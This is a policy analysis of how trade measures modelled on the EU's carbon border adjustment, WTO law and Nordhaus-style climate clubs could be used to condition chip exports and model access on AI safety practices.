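The definitions of a reportable incident in the EU's code and California's SB 53 differ more than their headings suggest. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a signatory of the code has five days to report the breach. Under SB 53, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The EU therefore couldn't treat the absence of reported incidents in California as proof that nobody had breached a developer's security.

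None of the three sets a common limit on risk. The two state laws mainly require a developer to publish its own limits and keep to them, so a cautious developer and a reckless one could both comply. The code goes further by naming four dangers that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also promise not to proceed with a model unless they judge its risks acceptable, but they choose the criteria themselves. Illinois's audits from 2028 would make American compliance easier to check, but they would not set an acceptable level of risk.

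So a shared standard exists for much of the paperwork, but not for how safe a model has to be. Governments could reasonably recognise each other's incident reports as soon as they agree on what counts as an incident. It would be premature for the EU to accept compliance with SB 53 in place of its own risk assessment.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security doesn't supply the missing standard. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", so a signatory that skipped a test could say that testing wasn't appropriate. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google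 and Meta did not sign, so the alerts would not cover some of the most important developers.

### What trade law requires of import rules

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on goods start from non-discrimination. Garg (2026) explains in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* that a member must treat all its trading partners equally and may not treat imports worse than domestic goods. Members also can't charge tariffs above the ceilings they have agreed to, and they generally can't use quotas or bans.

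A measure that breaks these rules can still be legal under an exception, for instance if it is necessary to protect human life or health or relates to conserving natural resources. But the government applying it can't discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries with the same conditions. Boute reports that most legal scholars expect CBAM to need one of these exceptions, partly because it exempts countries whose carbon markets are linked to the EU's.

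In the leading case, the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to use devices that let sea turtles escape from their nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim but ruled against the way the United States had applied the ban. American officials had demanded that other countries adopt essentially the same programme as their own, and had turned away shrimp caught with the device if the boat came from an uncertified country. The United States then agreed to accept foreign programmes that were "comparable in effectiveness", and the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme in 2001.

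If the same reasoning applied to AI, a country could require foreign rules to work as well as its own, but not to be identical. Country-level certification would be vulnerable to legal challenge if it had no route for individual companies, because a careful developer in an uncertified country is in the same position as a boat with the right device. Letting such a developer qualify through an individual audit would make the scheme fairer and easier to defend.

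An older case about petrol limits when governments can use difficulty as an excuse. The United States argued that assessing foreign refiners individually would be too difficult, and lost because established techniques for doing so existed. Boute uses the case to defend the EU's treatment of emission standards, for which no such techniques exist, and to criticise its treatment of fuel taxes. A government could similarly defend refusing to credit foreign AI safety laws today, but that defence would weaken as common testing standards developed.

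### Russia's case against CBAM

A WTO panel is examining CBAM in a dispute Russia began in May 2025, but it has not yet ruled. According to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns*, Russia is challenging the reporting duties, the method of calculating emissions, the default values and the verification requirements, among other things. An AI measure would need some version of most of these.

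Russia also claims that the EU's free allowances are an illegal export subsidy. A sector qualifies for them if its trade intensity multiplied by its emissions intensity exceeds 0.2, and exports count towards trade intensity. A sector with an emissions intensity of 0.8 and a trade intensity of 0.3 scores 0.24 and qualifies. If its trade intensity without exports were only 0.2, it would score 0.16 and fail. Russia argues that counting exports makes the benefit depend partly on exporting. A government that paid chipmakers' safety costs according to how much they exported would be open to the same complaint.

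The EU blocked Russia's first request for a panel in July 2026 but could not block a second, and the WTO set up the panel on 25 September, according to dpa-AFX's *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln* (2026). Thailand and 17 other members reserved the right to take part as third parties, according to Bangkokbiznews' *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’* (2026).

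The EU argued in *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026) that Russia can't rely on WTO rules for better access to the EU market while it wages war on Ukraine. The EU says it has suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its essential security interests. If the panel accepts that argument, it could decide the case without ruling on whether CBAM is fair to India or Thailand.

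Any ruling would also be hard to enforce. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases, because the United States blocked new appointments. The losing side can therefore keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. The EU and some other WTO members have agreed on a substitute appeals process for disputes among themselves, but the United States has not joined it. For an American AI measure, retaliation by trading partners is probably a bigger risk than a legal defeat.

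### The legal case over chips

WTO law prohibits most restrictions on exports of goods, including those imposed through licences, but it exempts export duties and taxes. A charge on chip exports is therefore easier to defend at the WTO than a safety condition, although the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The best defence of a safety condition is the WTO's security exception. It allows measures that a government considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, including measures on goods that directly or indirectly supply armed forces, or taken in an "emergency in international relations". Advanced chips can be used to train models for weapons design and cyberattacks. A conditional licence also restricts trade less than the outright refusals the United States already issues. When China challenged American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, the United States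 replied that the WTO was not the place to settle national security questions.

WTO panels have not accepted that governments can decide entirely for themselves whether national security justifies a trade restriction. In 2019 a panel upheld Russian restrictions on goods in transit from Ukraine, but only after checking that an emergency existed. In 2022 another panel rejected the United States' argument that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

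A safety condition could make it harder for the United States to defend its chip restrictions on security grounds. If a Chinese laboratory could get the chips by passing a safety audit, the United States could hardly argue that they were too dangerous for China to have. The defence would become weaker the more the condition depended on safety practice rather than military use.

The government would then have to rely on the exception for human life and health. It could argue that a model that escapes its developer or helps someone make a biological weapon can harm people in the exporting country. But if American laboratories could buy the same chips without an audit, the condition would look like arbitrary discrimination. China lost a case over its export limits on rare earths in 2014, partly because it had not placed even-handed restrictions on its own industry's use of them.

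The condition would be much stronger if the government required the same audit of domestic buyers, and weakest if it applied only to countries the government already regarded as rivals.

### The legal case over model access

API access falls mainly under the WTO's separate agreement on services. A member must generally treat all foreign suppliers alike. It has to open a service to foreign competition, and treat foreign and domestic suppliers equally, only if it has promised to do so for that service. Many members, including the EU and the United States, made such promises for computer services long before chatbots existed, so lawyers could dispute whether a particular use of a model is a computer service or something else, such as legal advice or education.

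The strongest argument for a safety condition on access is that it can apply equally to all developers. If French, American and Chinese developers all have to pass the same test, the foreign ones have little ground for complaint. The services agreement also has exceptions for protecting life, health and public order. It lets a government recognise another country's licences or certificates if other countries get a fair chance to show that theirs are as good.

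Even a rule that applies to all developers can burden foreign ones more. A government could set its compute threshold just above the largest domestic model, so that only foreign developers had to pay for audits. It could also require a foreign company to send its whole research programme abroad for inspection, while inspecting domestic companies at home. Foreign developers could argue that these rules protected local companies more than the public.

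A safety condition that exempted one large domestic developer could fail under WTO law, even if the danger were real. The United States faced a similar problem when Antigua challenged American laws that stopped foreign websites from taking bets from Americans. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict online gambling to protect public morals. But the United States could not show that it applied the ban equally to American companies that took online bets on horse races.

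Trade law places fewer limits on a government that stops its own developers from serving foreigners, as the United States did in June 2026. The WTO's services agreement, unlike its goods agreement, has no general ban on export restrictions. The United States therefore probably has more freedom to withhold API access than to withhold the chips that run the model.

### Customs duties on API access

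A charge on API access used to face another obstacle, because from 1998 WTO members repeatedly agreed not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions. PwC's *WTO electronic transmissions moratorium expires* includes cloud services and software downloads in that category. The agreement lapsed in March 2026, when ministers in Cameroon failed to extend it. Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) attributes the failure to disagreement over how long the extension should last. In July, IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) still described the renewal as having failed.

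Many countries are still bound by other promises not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions. PwC (2026) reports that 66 WTO members, accounting for about 70% of world trade, are going ahead with an Agreement on Electronic Commerce that bars these duties among them. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the lapse of the WTO moratorium to have little immediate effect, partly because many members have similar commitments in other trade agreements and would need time to organise collection. The United States and 22 others also promised in March not to impose the duties until at least May. The moratorium had lapsed once before, from 1999 to 2001.

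The lapse matters less for a true border adjustment than for an ordinary tariff. The moratorium covered customs duties, not domestic taxes such as value-added tax, so a token tax on both domestic and foreign developers was possible even before the lapse. A charge on foreign models alone would be a customs duty if the government collected it because the service came from abroad. A country with no other commitments could now impose such a charge. But if the country had promised equal treatment for foreign computer services, a developer's home government could still challenge the charge as discrimination.

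## Judging whether conduct abroad changes

A border measure can satisfy trade law and raise money without changing how anyone abroad behaves. Most of the evidence on CBAM's foreign effects comes from its reporting phase, before importers had to pay. So far there are more signs of foreign governments adopting carbon prices than of foreign mills cutting their emissions.

### Whether CBAM has spread carbon pricing

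CBAM gives foreign governments a financial reason to adopt their own carbon price. Resources for the Future's *How Carbon Border Adjustments Might Drive Global Climate Policy Momentum* gives the example of Mozambique, which sent more than 95% of its aluminium exports to the EU in 2019. That aluminium will be subject to a carbon price either way, but if Mozambique charges it, Mozambique keeps the revenue. CBAM also lets politicians who already wanted a carbon price blame the EU for it.

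In 2024, Resources for the Future still considered it unclear whether the EU would credit a carbon price charged only on exports. Under the November 2026 rules, as Haas describes them, a foreign scheme earns credit only if it also covers goods sold at home. This gives a country that uses most of its own steel much less incentive to price carbon. India makes roughly 150 million tonnes of steel a year and sent 4 million tonnes of CBAM-covered steel to the EU in 2025. A carbon price on its whole steel industry would apply to nearly 40 tonnes for every tonne that earned a credit. Fischer and Mehling (2026) argue in *Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM* that the crediting rules will determine whether CBAM keeps encouraging carbon pricing abroad, which they call arguably its most important effect on the climate.

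When the EU first discussed CBAM in July 2019, 57 carbon pricing schemes were operating or scheduled around the world. By May 2024, 75 were operating and covered about 24% of global emissions. The European Commission put the figures at about 80 schemes and 28% in 2025. Resources for the Future counted 44 steps towards carbon pricing or border measures in 37 countries between January 2019 and July 2024, but the count included countries where carbon pricing was only under discussion.

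These totals don't show how much CBAM contributed. In 2025 China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, all of which CBAM covers. But it had planned for years to add heavy industry, and only a small share of its steel exports goes to the EU. Resources for the Future acknowledges that governments may have had many reasons to act. Its other evidence is a count of media reports, in which mentions of carbon pricing and border measures roughly quadrupled in places that had no carbon price in 2019. Total media coverage did not grow in the same way, so CBAM probably increased discussion of carbon pricing, but that is still far from having a working carbon tax.

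*Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), a Bruegel working paper, has a stronger design. It covers 163 countries from 2014 to 2025 and finds that those more dependent on selling CBAM goods to the EU became more likely to adopt carbon pricing after 2019. Each extra percentage point of exposure raised the probability by about 2%. The effect was concentrated in high- and upper-middle-income countries. Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) says that poorer countries have barely responded, probably because they lack the money and staff.

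Even this comparison may overstate CBAM's effect. Several of the most exposed countries, including Turkey, Ukraine and Serbia, are candidates for EU membership, and members have to join the EU's carbon market. These countries would have had a reason to prepare for carbon pricing even without CBAM.

### A model of who would join

*The potential of Carbon Border Adjustments to foster climate cooperation* (Beaufils, Wanner and Wenz, 2026) combines a model of world trade with game theory to estimate how far carbon pricing could spread. Each country in the model compares the cost of paying CBAM with the cost of adopting a carbon price and joining the EU in a coalition. Its choice depends partly on which countries have already joined.

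The Potsdam Institute's *How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026) covers 43 countries and 56 economic sectors. With a carbon price of $100 a tonne in the EU alone, global emissions fall by 305 million tonnes a year. Adding CBAM raises the cut to 399 million. If other countries can respond, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also adopt carbon pricing, and the cut reaches 691 million. Their response adds about three times as much to the cut as CBAM does by reducing leakage.

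The size of the coalition depends strongly on how easily buyers can switch between suppliers in different countries, and also on CBAM's design. Covering more products or the emissions from electricity draws in more countries, while refunding carbon costs to exporters makes the coalition unattractive. In a working-paper version of the study, Beaufils, Wanner and Wenz (2024) found that a wider CBAM could bring in every country except China, India and Russia. China would join the current scheme only if the carbon price were below $20.

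Beaufils names Brazil and Turkey as countries already responding to CBAM, but neither is among the four that join in the model. South Korea, which does join, has had a carbon market since 2015, so the question is whether it would pay a much higher carbon price. The model also assumes that governments follow their economic interest, which leaves out elections and resentment of Brussels. It gives good reason to think that new carbon prices could matter more than reduced leakage, but it is much less reliable as a forecast of which countries will adopt them.

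### Clean steel for Europe, dirty steel for everyone else

A country can also reduce its CBAM bill without cutting emissions, by sending its cleanest goods to the EU and selling the rest elsewhere. Economists call this resource shuffling.

Suppose a country makes 10 million tonnes of steel a year. Its cleaner mills make 2 million tonnes and emit 1 tonne of CO2 per tonne of steel, while the others emit 2.5. If the country exports 2 million tonnes of steel with average emissions to Europe, the embedded emissions are 4.4 million tonnes and the full charge, at €75 per tonne of CO2, is €330 million. If it exports only steel from the cleaner mills, the charge falls to €150 million. The country's mills emit 22 million tonnes of CO2 in both cases.

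*The EU CBAM*, a report by Assous, Barré and colleagues for the think tank Sandbag, estimates that shuffling could reduce CBAM charges worldwide from €11.3 billion to €7.3 billion a year. CBAM also raises steel prices in Europe, which benefits foreign sellers. After allowing for those higher prices, shuffling would cut the net cost to exporting countries from €5 billion to €995 million.

In *The EU CBAM's real impact on India*, Assous, Barré and Oscari (2026) studied individual Indian plants and expect India to reduce its annual charge in 2034 from €762 million to €407 million without new investment, mainly by exporting flat steel from a plant at Hazira that makes some of its iron with natural gas. New rules limit this by preventing a factory with several production lines from reporting the emissions of only one. The estimates are sensitive to poor data. Sandbag cut its estimate for Indian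 crude steel from 3.75 to 2.13 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, partly because it switched to Indian government figures.

Early signs of the same pattern have appeared in real trade. Vriz, Cojoianu and colleagues (2026), in *Early signs that the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU–India …*, matched the export records of Indian steel companies with independent estimates of their emissions. During the reporting phase, high-emission companies sold significantly less to the EU, while low-emission companies maintained their exports. The EU was therefore buying cleaner Indian steel, but the finding doesn't show that any mill became cleaner. ESG News' *India Backs Steel Sector As EU Carbon Border Tax Pressures Exports* reports that Indian mills are looking for buyers in Africa and the Middle East.

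The EU could prevent shuffling by charging all of a country's steel at the national average, but then no single mill would gain much by cutting its emissions. Resources for the Future mentions a compromise in which cleaner companies can prove their own figures and the average applied to the rest rises. But in the example above, the clean mills would prove their figure of 1 tonne and the charge would fall back to €150 million.

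### A safe model abroad and an unsafe one at home

An AI developer could sell a compliant product in Europe and a noncompliant one elsewhere more cheaply than a steelmaker could. A steelmaker needs a clean furnace to make clean steel, while a developer can run one model with strict filters for European customers and loose ones for everyone else. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, shows that this is technically easy.

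Some safety practices are harder to confine to one market than others:

| Practice | Could a developer follow it for one market only? |
| --- | --- |
| Filtering requests and checking customers | Yes, by changing the settings for each account |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Yes, by making a second version |
| Reporting incidents | Yes, by reporting only those that affect that market |
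| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Only by paying for two large training runs |
| Containing a model during training and internal tests | Not if both versions come from the same run |
| Protecting the weights | Not if both versions use the same weights |

A government that wants to change what a developer does everywhere should therefore concentrate on the last three. The first two still protect its public from ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, but they do little against a criminal, who can attack a European hospital with the version sold elsewhere.

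Shuffling would also distort any evaluation of the measure. If regulators tested only the version sold in their own market, they would see an improvement even if the developer had left its versions elsewhere unchanged. They could buy access through ordinary accounts in several countries and send the same requests through each. They would also need a record of what developers did before the rule began, and they would need to compare developers that earn a lot in the market with those that earn little, as in the Bruegel study. With so few frontier developers, the comparison would be much weaker than one across 163 countries.

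### Objections from India and South Africa

India's main objection is that CBAM is unfair. Down To Earth reports that many developing countries question applying the same emissions standards to rich and poor countries. They cite the Paris climate agreement's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries should do more. But world trade law pushes the EU towards treating every country alike, so easing CBAM for India could make it harder to defend at the WTO.

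Estimates of the cost to India vary widely. The Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, warned that exporters might have to cut their prices by 15–22%, according to Maritime Gateway's *EU carbon tax from 2026 set to dent India’s steel, aluminium exports*. On the €5.09 billion of covered goods that India sold to the EU in 2025, that would be €760 million to €1.1 billion. Sandbag estimates a net cost of €79 million in 2034 because it assumes that India sends cleaner steel and that prices in Europe rise. Both estimates could be right about different companies, since the owner of an old coal-based mill doesn't benefit from the gas-based plant at Hazira.

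South Africa also objects on legal grounds. AlCircle's *South Africa considers countermeasures as international carbon tariffs broaden* reports that Mahendra Shunmoogam, a trade official, said CBAM potentially violates WTO rules and the Paris Agreement. He also said South Africa had asked the EU to treat the South African carbon tax as equivalent. The EU credits only the carbon tax a producer has paid, and South Africa's tax has large tax-free allowances, so the deduction would be small.

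Bloomberg's *South Africa Wants Same EU Carbon Border Tax Flexibility as US* (2025) reports that in August 2025 South Africa also asked for the flexibility the EU had just promised the United States in a trade deal. The request is hard to answer, because if a powerful country can negotiate easier terms, a poorer one has good reason to doubt that the measure is only about carbon.

The EU replies that the total effect is tiny. The Commission's model projects that CBAM will reduce the combined GDP of the least developed countries by less than 0.01% by 2035. Even in Mozambique, where exports of covered goods to the EU equal about 5.5% of GDP, the Commission expects aluminium output to fall by only 0.4%, because the country's smelter is relatively clean. A 2023 study predicted that African GDP would fall by 0.33–1.12%. The Commission rejects those figures because the study mostly assumed that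 CBAM covered all imports or that European producers kept their free allowances.

National totals can hide large losses in one industry. *The EU's CBAM* (Dolphin and Ferrucci, 2026) puts the mechanism's cost at no more than 1.2% of any trading partner's exports to the EU, but notes that it could be sizeable for steel and aluminium.

The EU has offered money and advice but few exemptions. It promised India €500 million to help cut emissions as part of a trade agreement that left CBAM unchanged, and it refused to exempt Ukraine despite the war. But Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, has accepted that countries like South Africa need more time (Daily Maverick, 2026). Resources for the Future cites a proposal for minimum carbon prices of $75 a tonne in advanced economies, $50 in richer emerging economies and $25 in poorer ones.

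A sliding scale of this kind would not suit dangerous AI models, because a stolen model does as much damage whether its developer was rich or poor. It would make more sense to hold all developers to the same standard and help those in poorer countries meet it, for example by paying for their audits.

### Nordhaus's climate club

CBAM puts pressure on other countries one product at a time. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a blunter approach, in which countries that agreed to a minimum carbon price would put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries that didn't.

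He began by explaining why voluntary agreements fail. A country pays the whole cost of cutting its emissions but gets only part of the benefit. If a tonne of CO2 does $25 of damage worldwide and a country suffers a tenth of it, the country's own interest justifies a carbon price of only $2.50. The country would be better off if everyone charged $25, but it would gain even more if all the others did and it did not.

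The table shows this calculation for a simple version of his model with ten identical countries. Members of an agreement set the carbon price that is best for the group. If one leaves, the others lower their price to suit the smaller group. One unit is the benefit a country gets from the emissions it would cut if it acted alone. The figures leave out the benefit from emissions cuts by countries that never joined.

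| Members | A member's net benefit if it stays | Its net benefit if it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

If all ten countries join the agreement, each gets 50 units. That is a hundred times the 0.5 each would get from its own cuts alone if every country acted separately. But any one country can get 81.5 by leaving, because the other nine still cut their emissions heavily. Countries therefore leave until only two or three members remain.

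A tariff on outsiders can make joining a carbon-pricing club worthwhile. In Nordhaus's example, the United States is deciding whether to join a club of rich countries with a carbon price of $25. Without a tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4% tariff on outsiders, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off, because it would avoid the other members' tariffs and collect its own.

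William Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff on a model of 15 world regions. No region joined the climate club when the tariff on non-members was zero. With a carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the potential gains from cooperation, and with a price of $50, a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not persuade every region to join. With middling tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average global carbon price than the $50 target, because so many regions stayed out.

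Nordhaus also considered charges based on the carbon in imports, which is how CBAM works, and found that they did little to attract members. Most emissions come from things that countries don't export, such as American coal-fired electricity. Beaufils and colleagues are more optimistic, but in their model too, China stays out at any high carbon price.

The club's results depend on two generous assumptions: that outsiders don't retaliate, and that members gain from their own tariffs because foreign sellers lower their prices. Resources for the Future points out that studies of recent American tariffs on China did not find such price cuts. But even if the trade effects in the American example were a sixth of Nordhaus's estimate, joining would still be worthwhile.

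### A club for AI safety

Nordhaus lists four conditions for a successful club: members share a benefit, each gains more than it pays in, they can penalise outsiders at low cost to themselves, and no member wants to leave.

Frontier AI is easier to cover than carbon in one respect, because far fewer countries matter. A two-country agreement achieves little for the climate, but one between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers. The number of countries that matter will grow as training gets cheaper. A club of the United States and its allies would be easier to form, and it would include the main suppliers of advanced chips and chipmaking machines. But an accident in a Chinese laboratory could still harm its members, however careful they were.

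Outsiders would lose access to chips, rented computing power, the best models or the members' customers, depending on which penalty the club chose. These penalties fit the third condition poorly. A tariff raises revenue for the countries that impose it, but refusing to sell chips means lost sales for the seller, and banning a foreign model deprives the members' own companies of a useful product. Nordhaus warns against penalties that hurt the countries imposing them, because governments are tempted not to carry them out.

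The penalties also weaken over time. Outsiders can build substitutes, as China is doing with chips, and each success gives other countries less reason to join or stay. A general tariff would not have this problem, because a country can't escape a 4% charge on its cars and clothes by making its own chips. An AI club could borrow this tariff from Nordhaus's design. In economic terms it is probably the strongest penalty available, but it would break current trade rules. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend those rules for climate change and said they should not use the approach for every worthy cause.

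His result for the $100 carbon price suggests caution about how much an AI club should demand. If the club required foreign inspectors to audit every training run, China would almost certainly refuse to join, and some allies might too. A requirement to secure model weights and report serious incidents would improve each member's safety less, but it might cover many more developers.

### How Europe reacted to the June cut-off

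When the United States cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, European politicians treated it as a reason to depend less on American technology. CEPA quotes European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying the case "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty". Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, called for Europe to build its own frontier AI and give European companies priority in its market.

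Salla's reaction is the more significant of the two because CEPA counts her among the parliament's most pro-technology voices. If people like her conclude that access to American models is unreliable, a supplier that sets conditions without other suppliers doing the same can lose customers it could reasonably expect to keep.

But these statements were immediate reactions to a cut-off that lasted only 18 days. Shortly before the cut-off, the EU had announced a plan to reduce its reliance on American chips, cloud services and models. The cut-off strengthened that existing policy, and measuring by how much will take years of spending figures.

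It is also weak evidence of how Europe would react to a safety condition, because the order depended on nationality and gave Europeans no condition to meet.

### A condition that allies help to set

Europe would plausibly accept a predictable condition that it had helped to write. CEPA quotes two researchers, Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter, who describe allied governments in a similar dispute over chipmaking machines as wary of controls that arrive as "a US legislative mandate rather than a negotiated arrangement". These governments object at least partly to how the United States makes the rules.

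CBAM offers some evidence that predictability helps. The EU published its methods, consulted foreign governments and gave producers more than two years to practise before anyone had to pay. Importers reported actual emissions for about 15% of covered goods from Ukraine in late 2023 and 78% in the second quarter of 2025, even though the country was at war. India still opposes CBAM, but it has agreed to technical talks on how to comply. However, the EU wrote CBAM alone, so this experience is not evidence that jointly written rules help.

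Resources for the Future cites the 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax as an example of a joint rule. If a country doesn't collect the tax from its multinationals, other countries can, so it gains little by staying out. But in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main enforcement rules after the United States threatened to retaliate. An AI agreement could also end up exempting its most powerful member if that member found the conditions inconvenient.

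At the G7 summit in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest models. This falls well short of a joint condition, because the US government would decide which countries qualified and could remove one at will. A joint version would need a published test that also applied to American customers and developers, and a promise of notice and a hearing before access was withdrawn from anyone who had passed.

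Even on those terms, Europe would probably keep investing in its own models, because it also wants the jobs and tax revenue. The terms would affect how urgently it invested and whether its developers followed the same safety rules as American developers.
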